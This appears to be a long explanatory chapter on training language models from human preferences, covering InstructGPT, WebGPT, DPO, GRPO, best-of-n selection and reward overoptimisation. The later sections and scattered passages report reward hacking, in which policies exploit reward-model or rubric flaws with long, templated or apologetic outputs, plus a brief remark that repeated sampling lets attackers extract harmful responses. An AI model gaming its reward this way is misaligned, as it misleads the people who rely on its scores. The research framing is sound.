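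Training the large policy took about 320 GPU-days, and labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written unpaid. A fair test would have been to pay labellers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, and then train a supervised model on those. Stiennon and colleagues said this was too expensive. Their results show that training with comparisons and PPO beat imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not how much of the gain came from the method and how much from careful paid labour.

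### InstructGPT

InstructGPT included demonstrations written by paid labellers, though the researchers still didn't equalise the hours. Ouyang and colleagues used three sets of prompts:

- About 13,000 prompts with demonstrations trained the supervised model.
- About 33,000 prompts with ranked responses trained the reward model.
- About 31,000 prompts from customers, with no labels at all, served for PPO.

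Over the whole of PPO training, the policy answered each of its prompts about eight times.

The reward model was also useful before PPO began. After one pass through the demonstrations, the supervised model started to overfit, as measured by its loss on held-out examples. But the reward model's scores and labellers' ratings of its outputs kept improving, so the researchers trained it for 16 passes and chose the final version by reward model score.

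The value network started as a copy of the 6-billion-parameter reward model, which was used for policies of every size. The largest reward models were unstable, which made them a poor starting point for the value network. In early experiments, the smaller reward model produced equally good policies. Using the same reward model throughout also meant that any difference between the policies came from the policies themselves.

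Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This was still true when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instructions and good responses. The largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time and GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time. GPT-3 is a weak opponent, since its training only taught it to continue text. Fine-tuning on demonstrations alone produced much of the improvement, and PPO added more. (PPO gave WebGPT a smaller improvement than best-of-n did.)

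The test prompts came from customers whose prompts weren't in the training data. But those customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and got similar results.

The InstructGPT paper also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models fine-tuned on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections consist mostly of tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

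On tasks where the response should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the two models differed little. InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

All this took far less compute than pretraining GPT-3, which used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. PPO for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the pretraining compute.

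### Mixing pretraining back in

The first policies trained with PPO did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, and worried that developers would avoid a method that made models less capable. To reduce it, they kept training the policy on ordinary text during PPO. The full objective became

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

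The first average is over customers' prompts x and the policy's responses y. The second is over texts z from GPT-3's pretraining data. This second average rises as the policy gets better at predicting those texts. The researchers set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining texts for every response. They called this version PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT refers to it.

The table shows results for the largest models, tested without examples in the prompt. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, and its score is the percentage it gets right. In the other tests, it answers questions about a passage, and its score measures word overlap with the right answer, out of 100.

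| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| QuAC | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Mixing pretraining updates into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning recovered most of the losses on SQuAD v2 and QuAC, and the resulting policy scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. The mixing did little for DROP, where most of the loss had already occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

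Increasing the KL penalty, a seemingly simpler way to keep the policy near an earlier model, did not restore the benchmark scores. The researchers tested this on the smallest policy, with GPT-3 itself as the reference model. Even a β of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, was not enough, and it greatly reduced the reward. The penalty probably failed because it only affects responses to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining texts cover far more of what GPT-3 had learned. Increasing γ also lowered the reward somewhat, but labellers' ratings hardly changed.

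InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that this happened because too few training prompts contained false assumptions. The model also did worse on instructions with several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. The researchers considered its greatest limitation that it usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3.

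### The best possible policy

PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error, but the policy it is looking for has an exact formula. For a fixed prompt, the objective is the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/ρ(y)] over outputs y from the policy. Because r(y) is the same as β log e^(r(y)/β), this can also be written as −β times the average of

log[π(y) / (ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

The bottom of the fraction would be a probability distribution if its values summed to 1 over all outputs. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

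π*(y) = ρ(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π*, the supervised model's distribution with each output reweighted by e^(r/β).

The best policy depends heavily on β. Summary B scored 1.3 and Summary A 0.4. With a β of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of B over A by e^0.9, or about 2.5, which equals the odds that a labeller prefers B under Bradley and Terry's formula. With a β of 0.05, it multiplies them by e^18, or about 66 million. Real training can stop well short of the best policy. In their sentiment test, Ziegler and colleagues found a clear gap between their policies and the optimum after two million episodes, though longer training closed most of it.

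Adding the same number to every score for a prompt multiplies the normalizer Z and each e^(r/β) by the same factor, so the optimal policy π* stays the same. A reward model's unreliable offsets between prompts are therefore harmless in principle, but they can make training less stable if nothing corrects for them.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula in reverse to do without a separate reward model. If π* is the best policy for some reward r, then r(y) = β log[π*(y)/ρ(y)] + β log Z. Bradley and Terry's formula depends only on the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both summaries, so it cancels. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers B to A becomes

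σ(β log[π(B)/ρ(B)] − β log[π(A)/ρ(A)])

The policy's log ratio, multiplied by β, now acts as the score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this score into the usual loss for comparisons and adjusts the policy directly. Suppose β is 0.1, the log ratio of B has risen to 3 and that of A has fallen to −2. The gap between their scores is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which predicts that 62% of labellers would choose B. If the labeller did choose B, training widens the gap. DPO needs no value network, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

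On Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, summaries from DPO's best policy beat the posters' own 61% of the time, and those from PPO's best policy did so 57% of the time. In a smaller test, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These comparisons don't establish that DPO is better in general, because PPO's results depend heavily on how well researchers tune it, and a public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried for dialogue did no better than the base model it was trained from. The largest models had 6 billion parameters.

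DPO also keeps the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry formula and their problems. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, often between other models' outputs, so nobody judges what the policy writes as training changes it. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy would overoptimise in the same way as one trained with PPO.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Researchers turned to reward models because they couldn't write a formula for success. For some tasks, though, a program can check the result, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running tests on code. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards as highly effective in both fields.

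In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using fixed rules to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that reasons before answering. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project from DeepSeek's own report, the model was rewarded for correct answers and for following the required format. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model for this model because of reward hacking, in which a policy learns to score well without doing the task properly.

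DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the whole answer. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate one is correct. DeepSeek added that a learned model for scoring steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking and would need retraining.

DeepSeek also replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network. *ArrowGEV* (2026), a paper on locating events in videos, describes the method. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose three of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about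 −0.8. If all eight are correct, or all wrong, the policy learns nothing from that question. A KL term still discourages large changes to the policy.

By June 2026, reinforcement learning was only one stage of DeepSeek's training process. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist model for each field, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO with prompts and rewards suited to the field. Different length penalties produced models that reason briefly or at length. DeepSeek then replaced the previous version's reinforcement learning stage, which had mixed several kinds of task, with on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token.

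Automatic checks don't help with a summary of a dating post, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. For such tasks, some researchers now have a language model check each response against a written list of requirements. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that policies learn to exploit these lists too.

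## Choosing the best of several outputs

Best-of-n generates n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Unlike PPO, it does not change the policy, so only the reward model needs training, but each answer takes about n times as much compute to produce.

Suppose a model writes a poor summary of a post 30% of the time, a fair one 60% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and a reward model ranks the three correctly. The chance that none of four samples is good is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so best-of-4 returns a good summary about 34% of the time. It returns a poor one only if all four samples are poor, which happens less than 1% of the time. Selection in effect creates a new policy without changing the model's weights.

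Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores for one prompt, so compressing the scores without reordering them, or adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt, doesn't change which output it selects.

The samples have to differ, which depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, all n outputs would be the same. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for best-of-n, and Nakano and colleagues used 0.8 for WebGPT.

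Each additional sample also helps less than the one before. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 outputs scores on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.8 above, and the best of 64 scores 2.3 above.

### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n sampling amounts to a new policy, and its KL divergence from the original policy can be derived using the ranks of outputs instead of their scores. Let u be the probability that a random output from the model scores lower than a given output. If the given output is also drawn at random from the model, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

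The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n ranks are below u, which has probability uⁿ. The derivative, n × uⁿ⁻¹, is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. With four samples, the very best outputs become four times as likely, and an output at the middle rank becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³).

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs:

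KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log u

For the best of n, the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Policy | KL divergence from the supervised model |
|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 nats |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 nats |
| Best-of-512 | 5.24 nats |
| Stiennon and colleagues' final PPO policy, 6.7 billion parameters | 14.0 nats |
| Stiennon and colleagues' final PPO policy, 1.3 billion parameters | 18.0 nats |

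By this formula, best-of-n would need about 3 million samples per prompt to move 14 nats from the supervised model, and about 180 million to move 18. It also can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the supervised model. PPO has no such limit, and once training has moved the model 14 nats, a typical output is over a million times as likely as before.

The same factor connects best-of-n to the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β). If the reward r is log u and β is 1/(n − 1), then e^(r/β) is uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore gives the same policy as ideal training on the logarithm of an output's rank. This reward is very low for low-ranked outputs but nearly the same for the top 1% and the top 0.1%.

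Stiennon and colleagues and many later researchers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the model never writes the same output twice. In the example with three summaries, four samples must include a repeat, and the true divergence is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The error can be much larger. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one. The divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

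The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that n samples rarely contain a repeat. Beirami and colleagues showed that its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. For best-of-64, if no output has a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. Long answers probably nearly meet this condition, but short factual ones don't. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already quite inaccurate with about 20 samples.

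Published charts that use the formula can therefore exaggerate how far best-of-n moves a policy, making the method look worse than it is. Even so, best-of-n usually compares well with reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues found that when best-of-n and PPO policies had the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. A plausible reason is that PPO also changes wording that has little effect on the score. Beirami and colleagues report that in later experiments, including those in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), best-of-n also gained at least as much as reinforcement learning for the distance it moved the policy.

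The output selected by best-of-n can beat a fresh sample from the same model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for best-of-64. If the model writes n + 1 outputs and best-of-n chooses from n of them, the remaining one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all. This win rate is based on the reward model's own scores, where even the narrowest margin counts as a win, and people prefer the selected output much less often.

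The term "rejection sampling" also refers to a procedure that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, in which the model keeps generating outputs until one passes a fixed score. If one output in 64 passes, the procedure takes 64 samples on average and moves the policy by log 64 (4.16 nats), with a win rate of 99.2%. It uses about as much computation as best-of-64 and gets slightly better scores, but it moves the policy further.

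### WebGPT

WebGPT answered questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its underlying model, GPT-3, couldn't look anything up, so Nakano and colleagues gave it a text-only browser connected to Microsoft's Bing search engine. At each step, the model received the question, the visible part of the current web page and a summary of its past actions, which was its only record of earlier steps. It then issued one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage.

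The quote command saved a passage with the page's title and site. Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop, ran out of actions (100 in the evaluations) or reached the maximum length of quotes. The model then received the question and its saved quotes, and wrote an answer that cited them. To prevent copying, the researchers removed search results and links that led to Reddit or Quora. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer.

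A pretrained model can't use the browser until it learns the commands, so people first demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions, spending around 15 minutes on each. The supervised model learned to imitate their commands and answers. To train and test the reward models, the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers that each had their own references.

WebGPT used its reward model for both PPO and best-of-n. In PPO, the policy received its score after browsing and writing an answer. It then wrote 15 more answers from the same quotes, which made training about twice as efficient. In best-of-n, the model repeated the whole process n times, with new searches and quotes each time, and the answer with the highest reward model score was kept.

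The table shows the results for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. A tie counts as half a win.

| Answers from | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | The supervised model | 68% |
| PPO | The supervised model | 58% |
| Best-of-64 | The people who gave the demonstrations | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | The highest-voted answers on Reddit | 69% |

The Bradley-Terry formula converts a 68% win rate to a score gap of 0.75 and a 58% win rate to a gap of 0.32. Selection therefore gained more than twice as much as PPO training. Applying best-of-64 to the PPO policy was hardly better than applying it to the supervised model, so the team left PPO out of its main evaluations.

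The system beat the demonstrators 56% of the time, which suggests that it learned something from the comparisons that it hadn't learned from the demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues noted that a model could also exceed 50% by imitating people but performing more consistently than they do.

For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions. An earlier system had won 23% of the time against the same kind of answers, though it used far less computation. The researchers still considered the comparison with the demonstrators more meaningful, because mistakes are hard to spot without references and WebGPT's style differed recognisably from a Reddit user's. Many questions on the forum also get only a few hurried answers, and people go there for original, simplified explanations, which the labellers hadn't learned to look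 for.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 75% of the best-of-64 answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Both scores were higher than GPT-3's but lower than people's.

Selection can only choose from what the model writes. The researchers asked the largest supervised model what a wedding looks like and collected 64 answers. Twenty of them mentioned America, and only four focused on another named culture. Best-of-64 would have returned the highest-scoring answer, which noted that there is no typical American wedding.

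### Why selection beat PPO

PPO and best-of-64 used the same reward model, so a better scorer can't explain the difference. Nakano and colleagues suggested four other reasons:

- Having many attempts may help simply because it uses more computation to answer each question.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training answers came from supervised models and best-of-n, so its scores may have been more reliable for these than for PPO's answers.
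- PPO needs careful tuning, and best-of-n doesn't.

The WebGPT team didn't test these explanations separately. The first two apply because best-of-64 does 64 times as much work per question, so the 68% and 58% don't compare the methods at equal compute. The third is consistent with how far the policies moved from the supervised model. The team stopped PPO at about 7 to 12 nats, depending on the model's size, whereas best-of-64 moves at most 3.2 nats, so the reward model was scoring less familiar answers during PPO.

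The team also tuned the supervised baseline, using people's judgments and reward scores to choose its sampling temperature and number of training passes. This closed much of the gap they had first seen between the baseline and PPO.

Combining the methods probably added so little for two reasons. Both optimise the same scores, so they can exploit the same errors. PPO also makes a policy's outputs more alike, which leaves less variety to choose from. Suppose PPO raises the average score by one standard deviation but halves the spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 outputs would then be about 2.2 of the original standard deviations above the old average, slightly less than the 2.3 that selection achieves without PPO. Nakano and colleagues proposed training the policy to produce a good best-of-n result instead of a good average.

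In summarization, where there is no web to search, best-of-n and PPO produced summaries of similar quality at the same reward, so the advantage of selection in WebGPT doesn't extend to every task. PPO is also more practical in a system with many users, because it needs to generate only one answer per question.

### More samples or a larger model

With a fixed amount of compute per question, a developer can sample more answers or use a larger model. The WebGPT team tried different combinations of model size and number of answers, with a policy and reward model of the same size in each. Choosing among several answers was usually an efficient use of compute, up to a point. Three of the efficient combinations became the team's main systems: best-of-4 with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 with 13 billion, and best-of-64 with 175 billion.

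The compute needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by n. The largest system therefore uses about 3,700 times as much compute as the smallest. The larger model accounts for a factor of 230, and the additional samples for a factor of only 16. The best use of more compute was thus to increase both model size and n, but model size much faster.

By the same estimate, best-of-16 with the 13-billion model uses slightly more compute than a single answer from the 175-billion model. Best-of-16 was among the efficient combinations, so 16 attempts by the smaller model evidently scored better than one by the larger. A 760-million model could make about 270 attempts with the same compute, but that would have been inefficient.

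These results depend on a second reward model, which Nakano and colleagues used to measure quality because asking people about every combination would have been too slow and expensive.

### Selecting with one model and grading with another

The score used to select an answer is a poor measure of its quality, because each additional sample is another chance to find an answer that the reward model overrates. The highest score cannot fall as samples are added, even if the selected answers get worse.

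Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a validation reward model on a separate set of comparisons. The original reward model selects the answer, and the validation model scores it. If the two models make different mistakes, the validation model will usually give a more realistic score to an answer that the original model overrates.

The simplest way to estimate the quality of best-of-n is to sample n answers, select one, grade it and repeat many times. For n = 64, each repetition takes 64 answers and produces a single grade. The WebGPT team reused answers by sampling a larger set of N once and averaging the grade of the selected answer over every possible group of n.

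This doesn't require going through the groups one by one. Sort the answers from lowest to highest by the selecting model's score. The answer in position i wins a group if the group contains it and takes its other n − 1 members from the i − 1 answers below it. Its chance of winning is therefore

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's validation score by its chance of winning, and adding up the results, gives the estimate.

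Suppose there are four answers, and in order of the selecting model's score they have validation scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7.

| n | Each answer's chance of winning | Expected validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.70 |

For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The second answer wins one of them, the third wins two and the fourth wins three, so the estimate is (0.4 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7) / 6 = 0.72. Going from three samples to four lowers the estimate, because the answer the selecting model scores highest isn't the one the validation model scores highest. With one question, this drop could easily be chance. If the average over many questions falls, the extra samples are probably doing harm.

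The estimates matched people's preferences well for up to 64 samples. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic with many more samples, because the validation model can be wrong too. It was trained on judgements from the same group of labellers, so any preference they had for impressive-looking references would probably affect both models. The validation score was also less reliable for policies trained with PPO, so human evaluation is still needed even when a second model grades the answers.

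### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

Researchers also used reward scores to select supervised models and decide when to stop training them. Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's supervised baselines by reward score because it predicted people's preferences better than the loss on held-out demonstrations did. The WebGPT team stopped training its supervised models after two to five passes through the data, depending on model size, largely because of their reward scores.

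For PPO, the WebGPT team set a limit on the KL divergence and chose the stopping point with the best reward score within that limit. They asked people to compare a couple of limits for the largest model and used the results to guide the choice for the smaller models.

Ouyang and colleagues used a similar method to select the models they compared with InstructGPT. For the GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, they kept the version of each with the highest reward score. For FLAN, the score improved little after about 400,000 examples, and the chosen version had been trained on 896,000.

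The InstructGPT team also used the reward model to choose a prefix, the text placed before each instruction to GPT-3. Two team members each spent an hour trying out prefixes and submitted their best two. The winning prefix was the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward score on a set of validation prompts. The prompted GPT-3 that labellers compared with InstructGPT used this prefix.

Stiennon and colleagues used scores to check how they had filtered their Reddit summaries. The summaries they had removed as too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable scored at least 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept.

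All this makes the reward model's errors harder to notice. If it overrated long, cautious answers, the chosen supervised model, the chosen GPT-3 prefix and the PPO policy would all tend to give such answers, and comparing their reward scores wouldn't reveal the problem. The risk is smaller when there are few options, because picking one of four prefixes optimizes the score far less than hundreds of rounds of PPO do.

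Selecting the competitors by reward score also made the comparison fairer, because it gave them some of the advantage that InstructGPT got from training on that score. The main results in both the InstructGPT and WebGPT papers came from people's choices, so a model couldn't win on reward score alone. But people can share the reward model's biases, especially when they supplied its training data. InstructGPT's test with new labellers and WebGPT's test with new contractors were therefore useful checks on the scores as well as on the policies.

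### Training on the selected outputs

Best-of-n has to generate n samples for every question. A developer can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on selected outputs, so that a single sample is more likely to be good.

OpenAI fine-tuned several commercial models, including text-davinci-002, on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. These models learned by imitation, not by the PPO method in the InstructGPT paper. Meta later used a reward model instead of labellers to select outputs. Beirami and colleagues describe how Meta further fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs.

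More recent methods try to train a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution with a single sample. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a proof by Gui and colleagues that this distribution has the highest possible win rate against the original model for a given KL divergence. The proof applies to models whose individual outputs are all very improbable. It makes best-of-n a sensible training target, but the win rate is again measured by the reward model, so if the scores are wrong, the policy learns to reproduce the wrong choices with a single sample.

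Selection can also produce training data for the next reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* describes earlier experiments in which pairing the best and worst outputs from a pool improved reward-model training. But another scorer often selects these pairs, and its mistakes can end up in the new comparisons.

### From preferred answers to correct ones

In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced best-of-n with a verifier for primary-school mathematics problems, according to *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (2026). A verifier estimates whether a solution is correct, rather than whether people will like it. Like a reward model, it scores each solution, but its training labels can come from checking final answers instead of asking people to compare solutions. Cobbe also co-wrote the WebGPT paper.

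When a program can check the result, the useful quantity is coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts, 64 attempts will include a correct solution 96% of the time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that in several fields with checkable answers, coverage grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. But a correct sample helps only if the system selects it. To narrow its choices, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs, filtered and grouped them by how they behaved when run, and submitted only a few.

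### Best-of-n in 2025 and 2026

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls best-of-n a particularly popular and effective way to use extra computation to improve an answer, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods. The survey of test-time methods describes several other ways to choose the winner. Self-certainty estimates an answer's quality from the model's own token probabilities, so it needs no reward model. PairJudge RM compares answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes 63 comparisons for 64 answers instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair.

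Other methods need less computation. Speculative Rejection, also covered in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, stops generating unpromising answers early. Blockwise best-of-n selects after each section of an answer rather than only at the end. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar balance between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples. Repeated sampling also helps attackers because it takes few resources to make many attempts to get a harmful response from a model and keep the one that works.

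Researchers now also try to predict when sampling is worth the extra computation. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* estimates how much a model will gain from best-of-n using its sampled answers, before any reward model scores them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses a simplified mathematical model to calculate when extra sampling beats extra training. Extra sampling works better under some conditions, but its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This makes sense for selection in general, since a model that almost never produces a good answer will rarely have one among its samples.

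Choosing n still requires a measure of quality other than the score used to select outputs. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) addresses the same problem as the WebGPT estimator, using samples from the original model to evaluate different values of n. In its tests on school mathematics with three language models, the reward score kept rising with n but accuracy peaked and then fell, which shows why a separate measure is needed.

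## When the score rises and quality falls

Training and selection both push outputs towards higher reward model scores, on the assumption that quality will also rise. At first it usually does, but with more optimisation the score keeps rising while people like the outputs less. Researchers call this overoptimisation and often link it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The adage covers both random errors in the score, which make the gains smaller than they look, and systematic flaws, which can turn the gains into losses.

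### Lucky errors and exploitable flaws

Suppose four summaries of the dating post each have a true quality of 1.0, and the reward model's errors on them are +0.5, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.4. The errors average zero, so the reward model isn't biased. Best-of-4 still returns the summary that scores 1.5, the one the reward model overrates most. Picking the top score favours overrated outputs even when they weren't produced to exploit the reward model's errors.

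Real summaries also differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better than average and luckier than average. If quality and error follow independent bell curves, Gao and colleagues proved that the expected quality of an output, measured from the average, is its score above the average multiplied by

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the two variances are equal, half of a high score's lead over the average is luck. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 64 outputs scores about 3.3 above average but is only about 1.7 better, and the best of 1,000 scores 4.6 above average but is 2.3 better. With more selection, quality rises less than the score does, but it never falls.

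Quality can fall while the score rises if a few of the reward model's errors are enormous, or if the model has learned a rule that holds only for the kind of text it was trained on. Suppose each extra ten words improves a summary by 0.1 up to 100 words, and makes it worse by 0.1 after that. If all the labelled summaries were shorter than 100 words, the reward model learns only that longer is better. A 150-word summary then scores 1.5, although its true quality is 0.5, and a policy in training gets a higher reward for every word it adds.

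Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers to InstructGPT prompts where people would have preferred short ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Unlike random errors, which differ from one output to the next, a flaw like this works on every prompt, so PPO can reinforce it thousands of times.

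### What labellers saw

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against rm3, the third of their four reward models, changing only the strength of the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the posters had written. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries even more, but they liked them less. Under the heaviest optimisation, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's choices.

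The paper shows summaries from a policy that had moved 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 for the team's final large policy. Over a 48-token summary, that is about 5 nats per token, so a typical token was well over a hundred times as likely as under the supervised model.

Nearly all these summaries follow one template. Someone "stubbornly" does or postpones something despite a reasonable offer of compromise, followed by three question marks. This is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, "thoght wise", and the summary ends with swearing about somebody's policy and a plea for help, often spelled "pls halp". The posts summarized this way include one by a man who wants to learn gymnastics and one by a tenant whose landlord won't fix the fridge. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The reward model's training data presumably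 included no comparisons involving text like this, so the model could not learn from them that people would hate it.

Overoptimisation also happens with fixed formulas, and replacing the learned reward model with the word-overlap metric ROUGE would have made it worse. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from their smaller supervised model and kept the best according to ROUGE or one of three reward models. Quality peaked sooner under ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level, than under any of the reward models, including one trained on only about 75% as much data as the main ones.

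### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing these curves precisely takes more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its score as the true measure of quality. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, this model chose the one it scored higher. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

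They measured distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas described the gold reward, each with two fitted constants, a and b, that differ between the methods.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at distance d | d(a − b d) | d(a − b log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
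| Distance at which all the gain is lost | a/b | e^(a/b) |

The peaks are where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, and for reinforcement learning it is a − b − b log d. (One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take some 24 million samples per prompt. Best-of-n thus avoids the worst of the decline because getting there would take too many samples. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, and it loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants.

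The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results well for samples of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite, but the several alternatives they tried fitted worse.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size, and b shrank as the proxy grew. The peak depends on b through an exponential, so a small reduction in b has a large effect. If b falls from a third of a to a quarter of a, the policy can move 7.4 times as many nats before the gold reward peaks, and the peak is about twice as high.

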